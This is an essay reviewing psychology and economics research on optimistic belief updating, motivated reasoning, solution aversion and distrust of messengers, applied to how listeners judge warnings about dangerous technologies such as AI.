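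A second difficulty remains even if researchers sort every trial correctly. The table shows people who all follow Bayes' rule exactly when they learn that an average risk is 30%. They differ in what they had thought the average was and in how they think their own risk compares with it.

| Own odds compared with the average | Thought the average was 40% | Thought the average was 20% |
|---|---|---|
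| Half | From 25% to 17.6%, a fall of 7.4 points | From 11.1% to 17.6%, a rise of 6.5 points |
| The same | From 40% to 30%, a fall of 10 points | From 20% to 30%, a rise of 10 points |
| Twice | From 57% to 46%, a fall of 11 points | From 33% to 46%, a rise of 13 points |

People who think they are safer than average revise their estimates of their own risk more after good news, while people who think they are in more danger than average revise them more after bad news. A group of fair reasoners who mostly thought they were safer than average could therefore look optimistic.

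The two difficulties also make each other worse. Under the original sorting, both trials in the "half" row count as bad news, because 25% and 11.1% are both below 30%. The fall of 7.4 points and the rise of 6.5 average out to a fall of about half a point. A trial would count as good news only if such a person first put his own risk above 30%. If he had thought the average was 60%, he would have put his own risk at about 43%, and he should then lower it to 17.6%, a revision of 25 points. A researcher who saw these three scores would conclude that he responds strongly to good news and ignores bad news, though he has made no mistake.

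Shah and colleagues compared participants' revisions with the Bayesian standard and found no sign of optimistic updating in five experiments. They cautioned that no robust test yet existed and that every available technique, including those they used, had important weaknesses.

Discover Magazine's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* argued that if the task misreads behaviour, brain scans that rely on it are uninterpretable too. Sharot and colleagues had reported that a region of the right frontal lobe responded less closely to bad news in the more optimistic participants, but that finding depends on having sorted good news from bad correctly. The article added that the objection also predicts people will look pessimistic about rare, pleasant events, and Shah and colleagues reported that they did. Learning that a pleasant event is less likely than you thought is bad news, so the same arithmetic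 that made people look optimistic about burglary should make them look pessimistic about prizes.

### Garrett and Sharot's reply

Garrett and Sharot answered that the sorting problem affects few trials. In two earlier studies, participants had estimated the average rate as well as their own risk, so the researchers could sort the trials the way the critics wanted, and the bias remained when they did.

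Garrett and Sharot's second answer was that the agents Shah and colleagues simulated did not resemble people. Most of the 52 simulated fair reasoners believed they were at less risk than average, and the ratio of their own odds to the average odds had a mean of 0.70. Garrett and Sharot found a mean ratio of 1.12 for real participants in one of their earlier studies, which was not reliably different from 1. Fair reasoners with a ratio of 1 treat good and bad news alike, as the middle row of the table shows.

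This second answer is weaker than it looks, because averaging ratios is misleading. Someone who thinks he has half the average odds of one misfortune and twice those of another has a mean ratio of 1.25, although the two cancel out. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge that a person can rate his own risks lower than other people's on average and still have a mean ratio of 1 or more, and that this happened in their data. So their participants may have made many of the low-risk judgements that make fair reasoners look optimistic.

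Researchers can avoid this problem by directly comparing each revision with the one Bayes' rule requires, given the participant's own answers. Garrett and Sharot did this for 32 people and found that they departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after good. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, made the same comparison for 27 people. Participants revised about 1 point more after good news than after bad, although Bayes' rule required them to revise about 1 point more after bad news. They fell short of the correct revision by 3.5 points after good news and by 5.5 after bad.

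This is the best evidence from the task that the bias exists, but participants revised their beliefs too little after both kinds of news, and the shortfall was only 2 percentage points larger after bad news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* likewise found that people generally revised their beliefs too little, as participants did in the old experiments with coloured chips. The comparison is also limited because it takes each participant's belief about his own risk as given. If a bad driver sincerely believes he is safer than most, Bayes' rule determines how he should revise that belief when he reads the accident statistics, but not whether he was wrong to hold it.

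Garrett and Sharot's third answer concerned the pleasant events. Shah and colleagues had to invent the statistics for these because there are no records of how often people do things like attend a friend's birthday party. Some of these events were also so common that participants could hardly raise their estimates. Most of the average rates, for both pleasant and unpleasant events, were low, which leaves more room to overestimate them than to underestimate them.

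Suppose the average rate of some event is 20%, and people guess at random between 0 and 100%. Those who guess too high are wrong by 40 points on average, and those who guess too low by only 10. If everyone then moves halfway to the true figure, the first group revises by 20 points and the second by 5, even though no one prefers one answer to another. Garrett and Sharot ran 1,000 simulations of this kind with each set of rates that Shah and colleagues had used. The random guessers looked optimistic about unpleasant events and pessimistic about pleasant ones every time. When the rates were spread evenly around the middle of the scale, a significant difference appeared in only 5% of the simulations, about as often as expected by chance.

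Both sides therefore agree that the task can make people look biased when they are not, but they disagree about which experiments did so. The original experiment was less prone to this problem because it used rates between 10% and 70% and told participants that the rates lay between 3% and 77%. Garrett and Sharot also ran a new experiment on ordinary events of the coming month, such as arguing with a relative or discovering a song one likes, using average rates from a survey of 227 people. Participants favoured good news about both pleasant and unpleasant events, a pattern that fits a real optimistic bias better than the critics' explanation.

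### Events that nobody hopes for or fears

Researchers can test whether the task itself produces the asymmetry by using events that are neither good nor bad. Burton, Harris and colleagues, a team that included three of the earlier critics, ran four such experiments in *Optimism where there is none* (2022). When participants learned how likely a neutral event was, they revised their estimates more if it was less likely than they had thought than if it was more likely. People have no motive to believe that neutral events are rare, so something else must have caused the asymmetry, and it might also explain the results for cancer and robbery.

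Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, dispute this. They object that the average rates were again too low for the scale, that each participant judged only about seven neutral events in each direction, and that the main statistical test treated repeated answers from one person as independent. They also object that Burton and colleagues pooled only three of their four experiments. When Garrett and Sharot pooled all four (500 participants), one of four alternative measures showed a clear asymmetry and the other three narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06 or 0.07). Garrett and Sharot count those three as failures to find an effect, but results so close to the threshold are poor evidence that there is none.

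They then ran the test themselves with 100 people, using events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. They had not registered their analysis plan in advance. With rates centred on the scale, they found no asymmetry in their main tests. But when they applied three of Burton and colleagues' other measures to the same answers, all three showed one. Two of these asymmetries ran in the opposite direction to the one Burton and colleagues had reported, and the third in the same direction.

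Garrett and Sharot consider those measures flawed. But two of the three compare people with Bayes' rule, as does the best evidence for the bias. A good measure should show no bias when there is nothing to hope for or fear, so this result weakens both sides' case. The dispute has had little effect on how other researchers use the task. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, a 2025 study, still sorted good news from bad by comparing participants' estimates of their own risk with the average rate, the method Shah and colleagues had criticised nine years earlier.

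### Experiments with a known right answer

Economists have avoided much of this trouble by designing experiments in which they know how strong each piece of news is. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Markus Möbius and colleagues (2022) gave students an intelligence quiz and asked them how likely they were to have scored in the top half. Each student then received several messages saying whether they had, and knew that each message was 75% likely to be correct. A "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a "no" a ratio of one third. Students who start at 50% should move to 75% after one "yes" or to 25% after one "no", whatever they believe about the average person.

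The students revised their beliefs too little after both kinds of message, and less after bad news than after good. Both errors were much smaller in a control experiment where the messages were not about the participant's own ability. David Eil and Justin Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, had found a similar pattern in people's beliefs about their own intelligence and physical attractiveness. Participants learned whether they ranked above or below another member of their group. They followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news their revisions were erratic and took too little account of the strength of the evidence. When similar information concerned something neutral, its direction did not affect how they revised their beliefs.

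In a later experiment, reported in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (2019), Alexander Coutts compared news about participants' own performance, news that affected only how much money they would receive, and news that affected neither. He found similar departures from Bayes' rule in all three cases, so he cautioned against attributing them to wishful thinking. In *Belief Updating* (2021), Kai Barron studied news about money alone. He found no asymmetry between responses to good and bad news, and on average his participants came close to Bayes' rule.

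People like receiving money, so a general preference for good news should have shown up in Barron's experiment, but it did not. The bias may be limited to news about a person's own talents and looks, where bad news hurts pride, and even there the findings conflict. A warning about a technology is not usually news about the listener's talents or looks, though it might come close for an engineer who has spent her career building that technology. How bad the news is for a particular listener is a separate question.

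Warnings can also frighten people, but these experiments did little to frighten participants. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann et al., 2024) describes experiments that used electric shocks. Participants had to identify visual patterns, knowing that some kinds might bring a shock. They identified a pattern correctly less often when it was one that might bring a shock. The effect was larger when the pattern was harder to make out, and higher rewards for accuracy did not significantly reduce it.

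This is good evidence that dread can distort judgement, which Hahn and Harris had doubted. Unlike people hearing a warning, the participants judged what they saw without being told what it was, and they faced a shock within moments. The finding about ambiguity may still matter for warnings, because an argument about a technology that does not yet exist leaves more room for interpretation than a table of accident statistics.

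### News about the world

Most of the experiments so far concerned a participant's own future, body or bank balance. A warning about a technology is a claim about the world, and people may respond to such claims differently. Michael Thaler tested this in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, with questions about topics such as cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness. Participants first gave an estimate they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their estimate, and judged how likely the message was to have come from a reliable source.

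Participants considered the two messages equally plausible, so neither message gave them a reason to trust the source more. If they trusted "more children survive than you thought" and doubted "fewer children survive than you thought", they were favouring good news. Thaler found no such tendency across more than 1,500 participants. His estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as those he had measured for politics and for people's own performance.

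People seem to treat news about the world unevenly when they have taken a side. Kappes and Sharot cite a study from before the 2016 American presidential election, in which voters revised their predictions more when told that their own candidate was leading than when told that the opponent was. Cass Sunstein and colleagues found a related pattern when they gave participants a new forecast of global warming, either milder or more severe than the previous one. People who doubted that climate change was man-made or dangerous revised their beliefs more after the milder forecast, while people who strongly believed in the danger revised theirs more after the more severe one.

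The believers' reaction is the opposite of what a preference for good news would predict. Both groups seem to have given more weight to the forecast that agreed with what they already thought. That could be partisanship or a fair distrust of sources who report something surprising. The experiment cannot separate the two because it did not measure how reliable each participant thought climate forecasters were before hearing from them.

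Kube, Wullenkord and colleagues (2023), in *How people update their beliefs about climate change*, also objected that Sunstein and colleagues had tested a single belief with a single piece of news, and that the news was invented. Kube and colleagues therefore adapted the full update task to real scientific projections of floods, water shortages, species loss and other harms. They registered in advance their prediction that people would respond more to good news.

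The first experiment, with 278 people in Germany, found the opposite. About 60% of participants gave more weight to bad news and 35% to good news, although the average difference was small. The experiment had two flaws. It asked participants how likely they were to be affected themselves, but then showed them the general probability of the event. Some of the probabilities were also as high as 99%, which almost everybody underestimates, so almost everybody received bad news about those events. The second experiment, with 306 people, corrected both flaws and found that 48% gave more weight to bad news and 46% to good news, with an average difference close to zero.

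The lean towards bad news in the first experiment may therefore have come from its design, but neither experiment supports the idea that people discount bad news about the climate. Most participants were well educated, and about 70% were women. They had answered emails, public notices and social media posts, so they may have cared more about the climate than most Germans do. In both experiments, those who cared less about the environment tended to give more weight to good news, which fits what Sunstein and colleagues found. But differences in environmental attitudes accounted for only about 2 or 3% of the variation between participants.

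Halfway through each experiment, some participants watched videos explaining how people misjudge risks and describing the optimism bias. The videos did not change how participants weighed good news against bad. This is weak evidence about whether such lessons work, because the participants had shown no optimism bias to correct.

### A forecast that includes everyone

Kube and colleagues suggest that people may be hopeful about their own lives and gloomy about the world. An experiment by Garrett and Sharot, two of the bias's main defenders, is consistent with this (*How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, 2014). Participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad, both for their own risks and for how often misfortunes befall people in general. Their earlier beliefs accounted for the difference in the estimates about people in general, but not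 in the estimates about themselves. Garrett and Sharot therefore found no wishful thinking about the risks of the population as a whole.

The best evidence that people discount bad news concerns how they apply an average risk to themselves. A smoker who learns that half of smokers die of their habit can accept the figure and still believe that he will be in the other half. A forecast of human extinction leaves no room for exceptions, so a listener who wants to escape the conclusion has to doubt the forecast itself. Experiments on how people respond to news about the world, rather than about themselves, are a better guide to that kind of doubt, and they find little or no general preference for good news.

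Fear may change how much people discount bad news, but researchers do not know in which direction. Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking when people were threatened with a shock and the evidence was unclear. Yet Kube and colleagues cite an experiment in which the optimistic update bias shrank when people felt threatened, perhaps because people in danger need to notice bad news. People may also believe reports of hazard more readily than reports of safety. None of these experiments used a forecast of extinction, which is a larger threat than a shock but far less immediate.

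Dismissing a warning is therefore not enough to show that a person discounted it because it was bad news. Showing that requires evidence about the person, and the simplest evidence is how they treat equally strong reassurance. People can test themselves by writing down their estimate of the risk before reading a warning, then asking afterwards how an equally convincing reassurance would have changed it. The answer will be partly guesswork, since people do not always know how they would have reacted.

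He should compare the two movements in odds, because percentage points can mislead him as they misled users of the update task. Suppose he starts at 10%. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise his estimate to 25%, and an equally strong reassurance should lower it to about 3.6%. Those responses are fair, although the first is a change of 15 points and the second a change of about 6. If he had instead risen to 16% and fallen to 4%, he might have thought he was being fair because he moved 6 points each way. But the warning would have multiplied his odds by only about 1.7, while the reassurance would have divided them by about 2.7.

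The two pieces of news have to be equally strong. The engineer's warning was stronger evidence than her silence would have been, so a fair listener should react more to the warning, even when he compares the two in odds.

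## Checking what the listener would lose if the warning were true

A person who rejects a warning about a technology may be protecting something, such as his salary, a political conviction or his peace of mind. Noticing this can help an observer look for bias, but it does not refute him, for the reason Lewis gave. It helps only if there is a believable account of how a wish could influence a conclusion, since people usually cannot believe something just by deciding to.

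### How a wish gets into a conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda separated two kinds of goal that people bring to a question. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be. A person with a directional goal wants one answer in particular. Accuracy goals generally make people think harder. In one experiment, participants who expected to go on a date with a man used better methods to work out what drove his decisions than participants who did not. (Kunda noted that they may also have hoped to find that he would like them.)

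On Kunda's account, directional goals work less directly than the phrase "wishful thinking" suggests. People try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Their wish affects where they look for that support. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember more of her good marks than her bad ones, and come up with a theory about why people like her succeed. She feels objective because she does not notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. If the evidence against her is strong, she will often have to accept it.

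People's wishes can also affect how hard they check a claim. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people tend to ask "Can I believe it?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe it?" of an unwelcome one. Almost any claim has some evidence for it, so a welcome claim usually passes. Nearly all evidence has some flaw, so a person who wants to reject an unwelcome claim can usually find a reason.

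Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated this in a 1992 experiment, described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. They told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it turned green. The researchers told some participants that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the same result was good news for one group and bad news for the other. Participants who got bad news waited longer before accepting that the test was finished, and were more likely to test themselves again. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more unusual things in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

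Some of this extra checking may have been fair. Healthy people have good reason to doubt a test that says they are ill, and anyone should double-check a surprising result. The experiment shows that people check bad news more carefully, but it is less clear that they check it more carefully than they should.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the later research and describes this kind of uneven evaluation as the clearest sign of motivated reasoning. The evidence on memory is weaker. People remember agreeable information only slightly better than disagreeable information, perhaps because they have to remember a fact to argue against it.

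Ordinary life limits motivated reasoning, because people need accurate beliefs to get by. A man cannot keep believing he is a great sprinter if he loses every race. A belief about human extinction is not tested this way, and one listener's opinion will rarely change what happens. If the catastrophe comes, he will die in it whether or not he believed the warning. Until then, disbelief spares him the worry, the unwelcome politics and perhaps a change of career. To find his motive, an observer should therefore ask what he would lose by believing the warning, which is usually much less than he would lose in the catastrophe.

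### Dislike of the remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed in *Solution Aversion* that people may doubt a problem exists because they dislike the remedy it seems to require. In one of their experiments, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then evaluated a policy for dealing with the rise. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise by at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

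Campbell and Kay kept the forecast the same and changed only the remedy, so a general distrust of climate science cannot explain the gap. But their experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, and not all were Republicans. If 40 Republicans had read each version, for example, the margin of error on the 33-point gap would have been about 20 points either way. Readers may also have judged the source by the remedy. A Republican who sees a forecast next to a call for a carbon tax may suspect that the forecast's author is a campaigner who exaggerates, and that suspicion could be fair.

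Liberals reacted similarly to a different problem. When the proposed remedy for violent break-ins was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) describes the same finding in reverse, saying that liberals were much more worried about intruders when told that gun control would reduce the violence than when told that it would increase it. Both descriptions fit, because comparing two remedies doesn't show whether the disliked one made the problem seem smaller or the favoured one made it seem bigger.

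Researchers met the same difficulty with COVID-19. Heterodox Academy's *What ‘civic dialogue’ programs leave out* reports that political views explained the difference in concern between liberals and conservatives better than direct experience of the disease did. Conservatives may have played down a threat that could justify government intervention, or liberals may have played it up, and the data could not show which happened more. In an experiment with 438 Americans, *Not My Pandemic* found that conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the researchers highlighted government regulation. Highlighting market solutions made liberals less willing to support emergency authorization of the vaccines, though this opinion about policy does not show that they thought the disease less dangerous.

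A listener can test himself for bias by imagining the same forecast with a different remedy. Someone who thinks a ban on AI research would be a disaster can ask how likely the danger would seem if engineers could remove it with a simple software patch. Someone who has always wanted to break up the big technology companies can ask how likely the danger would seem if the only remedy were to give those companies more power. In both cases, the estimate should stay the same.

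### A threatened belief in a just world

Many people believe that the world is broadly fair and that people tend to get what they deserve. A disaster that kills innocent children doesn't fit this belief. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that people protect the belief by doubting the disaster.

*Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes two experiments. In one, 97 students read an article about global warming that opened with facts and ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the apocalyptic ending and were less sceptical after the hopeful one. In the other, 45 volunteers watched a video that used children in danger to illustrate the threat. Half had first unscrambled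 sentences such as "prevails justice always", to put them in a just-world frame of mind. Those volunteers were more sceptical about global warming afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

These experiments were small but influential. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), including Feinberg, called the originals underpowered and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 participants. Research on related ideas gives little reason for confidence in the findings. In an earlier experiment, people inclined to defend the existing social system reportedly became more willing to protect the environment when a message presented this as patriotic. Researchers who repeated it published their results as *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*. In *Correlates of climate change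 skepticism*, Leka and Furnham (2024) measured just-world belief and several other traits in 502 European adults and found that political ideology was the most consistent predictor of scepticism.

A sceptic may be rejecting the warning to defend his belief in a fair world, but his politics are probably a better explanation.

### Choosing not to know

People sometimes refuse free information that might help them. The economists Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein reviewed this behaviour in *Information Avoidance* (2017). For example, many people at risk of Huntington's disease decline the genetic test that would show whether they will develop it. This can be reasonable, because the disease has no cure and the knowledge may be hard to live with, though it would also help them plan.

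The best-known evidence comes from investors. In *The Ostrich Effect* (2009), Niklas Karlsson, Loewenstein and Duane Seppi found that investors looked at their portfolios more often when the market was rising than when it was flat or falling. They could still hear about a fall on the news, so they were avoiding finding out what it had done to their own savings. A later study of American investors, co-written by Loewenstein and Seppi, found that log-ins dropped by 9.5% after the market fell. But a 2014 study of British investors found that they checked more often after both rises and falls.

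Someone who avoids a subject may correctly weigh all the evidence he sees and still end up far from the truth, because he has seen so little of it. He can honestly say that he has never seen a good argument for the danger, but he is mistaken to conclude from this that there isn't one.

Campaigners often suggest that people avoid warnings of extinction because they cannot bear to think about death, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the barriers that keep the public from engaging with warnings about AI. Dread of death may help explain why the subject is unpopular, but it cannot alone explain why the people who give these warnings believe the danger is real and their listeners don't, since both groups presumably dread death.

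### Livelihood and life's work

Believing a warning can also take away people's pride in what they have done. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, took many years to accept that it might be dangerous. In an interview quoted in PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, he said it is very hard on the ego to accept that decades of work might threaten humanity. "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it," he said, and he suspected the same was true of others.

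This is testimony, and no experiment supports it. It deserves some weight because people rarely volunteer that vanity distorted their judgement. But people do not always know why they used to believe something. AI also became much more capable over those years, so Bengio might have changed his mind when he did even with no pride at stake. And someone who has changed sides can easily assume that his old view was wrong and explain it by his motives, without examining his reasons for holding it.

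There is better evidence that a person's role can bias his judgement. In experiments in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident and randomly assigned them to play the injured man or the person he was suing. Although participants could earn money by correctly predicting what a judge would award, those who played the injured man predicted a higher award than those who played his opponent. The gap was much smaller when participants read the documents before learning which side they were on.

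Because the researchers assigned the roles at random, the two groups should have started with the same beliefs on average. But people choose their real jobs. Those who think a technology is dangerous may refuse to help build it, and those who think it harmless are unlikely to make a career of warning about it. Builders may therefore worry less than campaigners even if neither salary nor pride has affected anyone's opinion.

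### Reasons to want a warning to be true

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, lists many reasons why people might not want to believe that AI could end humanity. It says almost nothing about why anyone might want to believe it, though there are several possible reasons.

A listener's sense of belonging can be at stake. A person whose friends and colleagues all think a catastrophe is coming may lose some of them if she says she has stopped believing it. Depending on where people work, they can feel pressure either to share the worry or to dismiss it. The AI researcher Jeff Clune has said that it was once almost dangerous for a researcher's career to admit to being worried. Someone at an organisation that exists to prevent a catastrophe may find it just as awkward to say they don't expect one.

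The hope of vindication can also bias a listener. Someone who has predicted disaster for twenty years will seem farsighted if the danger turns out to be real and foolish if it doesn't. Even if he doesn't want the disaster, each alarming discovery is a small personal victory for him. Like Kunda's student with her marks, he may remember these discoveries better than the quiet years between them.

Researchers, charities and journalists who specialise in warning about a danger also have a stake in the question, because their work depends on other people continuing to take the danger seriously. The lawsuit experiments suggest that this could affect what they sincerely believe, since the role influenced participants on both sides of the case. Those participants had played their roles for less than a day, while a professional may have done so for decades.

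Finally, some people wish the technology had never been invented, perhaps because it threatens their trade or makes the world less familiar to them. A warning of extinction offers the strongest possible reason to stop it, and these people may find the warning more convincing because they already want the technology stopped. This is solution aversion in reverse, and the results on break-ins and COVID-19 are compatible with it.

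One person can also have motives both to believe a warning and to doubt it. Some people who warn about AI love technology and hope that AI will cure diseases, so they would be delighted to learn that it was safe. These experiments don't show which motives are stronger in the argument about AI.

### Separating wishes from prior beliefs

Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that people who reason well are more prone to this, and called the effect "motivated numeracy". In their experiment, some of the 1,111 American participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who did not, but at a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is the biggest number.

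People who were good with numbers were more likely to see this. Other participants saw the same figures in a table about whether banning concealed handguns had reduced crime. They were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and this gap was wider among the more numerate. Kahan proposed that numerate people could do the extra arithmetic but did it mainly when they disliked the answer they got at a glance.

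Later results conflict. In 2020, Matthew Nurse and Will Grant found a similar pattern with figures about climate change, but a preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues, published in 2021, did not find that more numerate people were more biased. Hutmacher and colleagues cite some studies in which better scientific reasoning goes with less motivated reasoning, others in which people use their abilities to defend what they already think, and others in which neither happens. An observer therefore cannot assume that a clever sceptic is either more or less biased than a dull one.

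Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a more basic objection in 2020. People's politics predict both what they want to be true and what they already believe. When an experimenter shows a welcome result to one group and an unwelcome result to another, the welcome result is usually also the expected one. If the groups react differently, their prior beliefs may be the cause, and giving less weight to a surprising study can be fair.

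This objection applies less to the handgun table, because what a table shows does not depend on what the reader believed beforehand. But people have limited patience, so they can't check everything. A shopkeeper who recounts the till only when the total looks wrong is using her time sensibly, though she will miss errors that produce a plausible total. Someone who expected handgun bans to work may likewise have checked the table only when it seemed to show that they had failed. The experiment can't show whether any readers who did this were saving effort or wanted the bans to work.

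Celniker and Ditto tried to separate the effects of prior beliefs and preferences in a 2024 study that Hutmacher and colleagues describe. They asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy, some without knowing its findings. Both prior beliefs and preferences contributed to biased judgements. This suggests that preferences have some effect of their own, but the separation is imperfect because people may believe a policy works partly because they want it to.

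### Asking whether the motive explains the opposite belief

An observer who suspects a motive behind someone's reaction to a warning can ask whether they would have found one for the opposite reaction too. Suppose an engineer rejects a warning about the product she works on, and a critic says she is protecting her salary. If she had accepted the warning, the same critic might have said she wanted her work to seem powerful. If he would have found a motive either way, his explanation is not evidence of why she rejected the warning.

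Most of what a listener has at stake can be made to explain either reaction.

| What is at stake | How it could encourage disbelief | How it could encourage belief |
|---|---|---|
| The remedy | He thinks a ban would be a disaster | He has wanted a ban for years |
| Work | She builds the technology | She earns her living by studying its dangers |
| Reputation | He has called the danger imaginary | He has predicted the danger in public |
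| Friends | Hers think the worriers are cranks | Hers think the sceptics are reckless |
| Attitude to change | He is impatient for the benefits | He would rather things stayed as they are |

Before hearing the listener's opinion, the critic needs to work out what she would lose if the warning were true. He also needs a comparison group. Suppose that 60% of engineers whose salaries depend on the product reject the warning. If 60% of equally well-informed engineers elsewhere also reject it, the critic has no evidence that the salaries biased them. If only 30% of the engineers elsewhere reject it, the difference is worth investigating, though sceptics may simply have been more willing to take the job.

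Solution aversion does well on this test because it predicts that belief will change when the remedy changes, and in which direction, which an experiment can check. Bengio's explanation does less well. If people resist warnings out of pride in their life's work, AI's pioneers should be slower to worry about it than newcomers who know as much, but someone would have to compare the two groups to find out. Bengio's own case can't settle this, because he had the same life's work to protect when he changed his mind.

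### Considering the opposite

People judge evidence more fairly when they consider how they would have judged the opposite result. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated an experiment in which two conflicting studies of the death penalty had left each side surer of its own view. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which did little to reduce the bias. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this reduced the bias much more.

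Kunda's explanation is that wanting to be accurate helps only if people know a better way to think and can see that they need it. People who already feel objective see nothing to correct when told to be objective, but a specific question gives them something to do.

Related methods worked in several later experiments. Babcock and Loewenstein asked participants in their lawsuit experiment to list the weaknesses of their own side's case, and the two sides' predictions moved closer together. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked car experts to value a used car after hearing someone suggest a price. The suggestion influenced them less if they first had to think of reasons it might be wrong.

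The method can also backfire. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people to think of either two or ten ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten judged the actual outcome more inevitable, apparently because ten were so hard to think of. A listener should therefore look for only two or three good reasons why he might be wrong.

Considering the opposite means applying the same tests to both conclusions, though one may still fairly turn out to be more probable. Suppose a listener dismisses the engineer's warning because she is speaking outside her speciality and has given no figures. He can ask whether he would have noticed either fault if she had said the technology was safe. If not, he should either discount her reassurances as heavily or give her warning more weight. Someone who believed the warning at once can ask whether he would have found her convincing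 if she had dismissed the danger on equally thin evidence.

It also matters when people make this check. Philip Tetlock found that participants who knew they would have to justify their judgements were less biased, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards made no difference, presumably because they had already taken in the evidence in a biased way. A listener should therefore decide what would count as a serious fault in a warning before reading it.

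None of this helps with evidence a person never reads. Someone who suspects he has been avoiding a subject can ask a well-informed person on each side to recommend the best short case for their view, and commit, before he knows what the two cases say, to reading both.

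## Judging the motives of the person who warns

A listener who has checked his own reasons for doubting a warning may still doubt the person who gives it. He can seldom test the argument himself, so it makes sense to ask what that person stands to gain. A mechanic who sells brakes has a reason to recommend new ones. If he says the old ones are fine, he gives up a sale, and the driver has good reason to believe him.

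A speaker's personal interest in a warning should lower a listener's trust only as far as it makes her likely to warn when there is no danger. A surgeon earns money from operations, but if she recommends them only to patients who need them, her fee is no reason to doubt her. Almost everyone who gives advice for a living gains from being believed, including people whose advice is excellent. Suspicion is fair when the listener has some idea how often people in the speaker's position raise false alarms. It is unfair when he would have found a bad motive whatever the speaker said, or when he resents her for the news.

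### Disliking an innocent messenger

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people react to someone who brings them bad news. *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes the first. A research assistant drew a number from a hat, and participants won $2 or nothing depending on whether it was odd or even. The assistant handed the number to a colleague, who only read it out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than participants who won did.

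In another experiment, participants imagined a hospital appointment with two nurses. One told them the result of a skin biopsy, and the other was there to book their next visit. When the result was cancer, participants liked the first nurse less, but not the second. People also disliked messengers more when the bad news was unexpected or seemed senseless. Participants who imagined a three-hour flight delay rated the employee who announced it especially low if another plane had taken their flight's departure slot.

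John and colleagues suggest that people want bad luck to make sense, and so look for someone who intended it. In one experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought that the researcher who told them so had been hoping they would lose, though she had no control over the headline. Such a result alone shows only that suspicion and dislike occur together, and either could cause the other. In two further experiments, the researchers varied what participants knew about the messenger's motives. Participants disliked the bearer of bad news less when they knew that person wished them well, so suspicion probably causes some of the dislike.

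These experiments mainly measured liking, and a patient can dislike a nurse and still believe her. One did find that people also judge bearers of bad news to be less competent. That finding matters more for a warning about technology, because the listener has to rely on the speaker's competence. The messengers in the experiments also had no responsibility for the bad news, whereas an executive who warns about a technology his own company is building has some. A listener who holds this against him is not making the same mistake as the participants who disliked the messenger after failing to win $2.

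Telling people about the tendency to suspect the motives of those who bring bad news probably will not cure it, according to researchers' comments in Associations Now's *How to Bear (and Be the Bearer of) Bad News* (2019). A listener may do better to imagine the same speaker, with the same job and salary, announcing that the danger has passed. If he would not have questioned her motives then, the warning itself may have prompted his suspicion.

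### Expecting the worst motive

People who give warnings often have several motives. A scientist who warns about a virus may want both to save lives and to win a grant. In *The worst-motive fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020) proposed that observers tend to assume a person's worst motive is the main one.

The study tested this with short stories. In one, a politician wants to hire an engineer she knows, both to help him after he lost his job and to have him send messages that trick her opponent's supporters into voting on the wrong day. He refuses to send them. She can now either give him ordinary computer work, which helps him but misleads nobody, or hire a hacker who will mislead the voters. Participants predicted her choice, said what they would choose themselves, and rated how good or bad each motive was.

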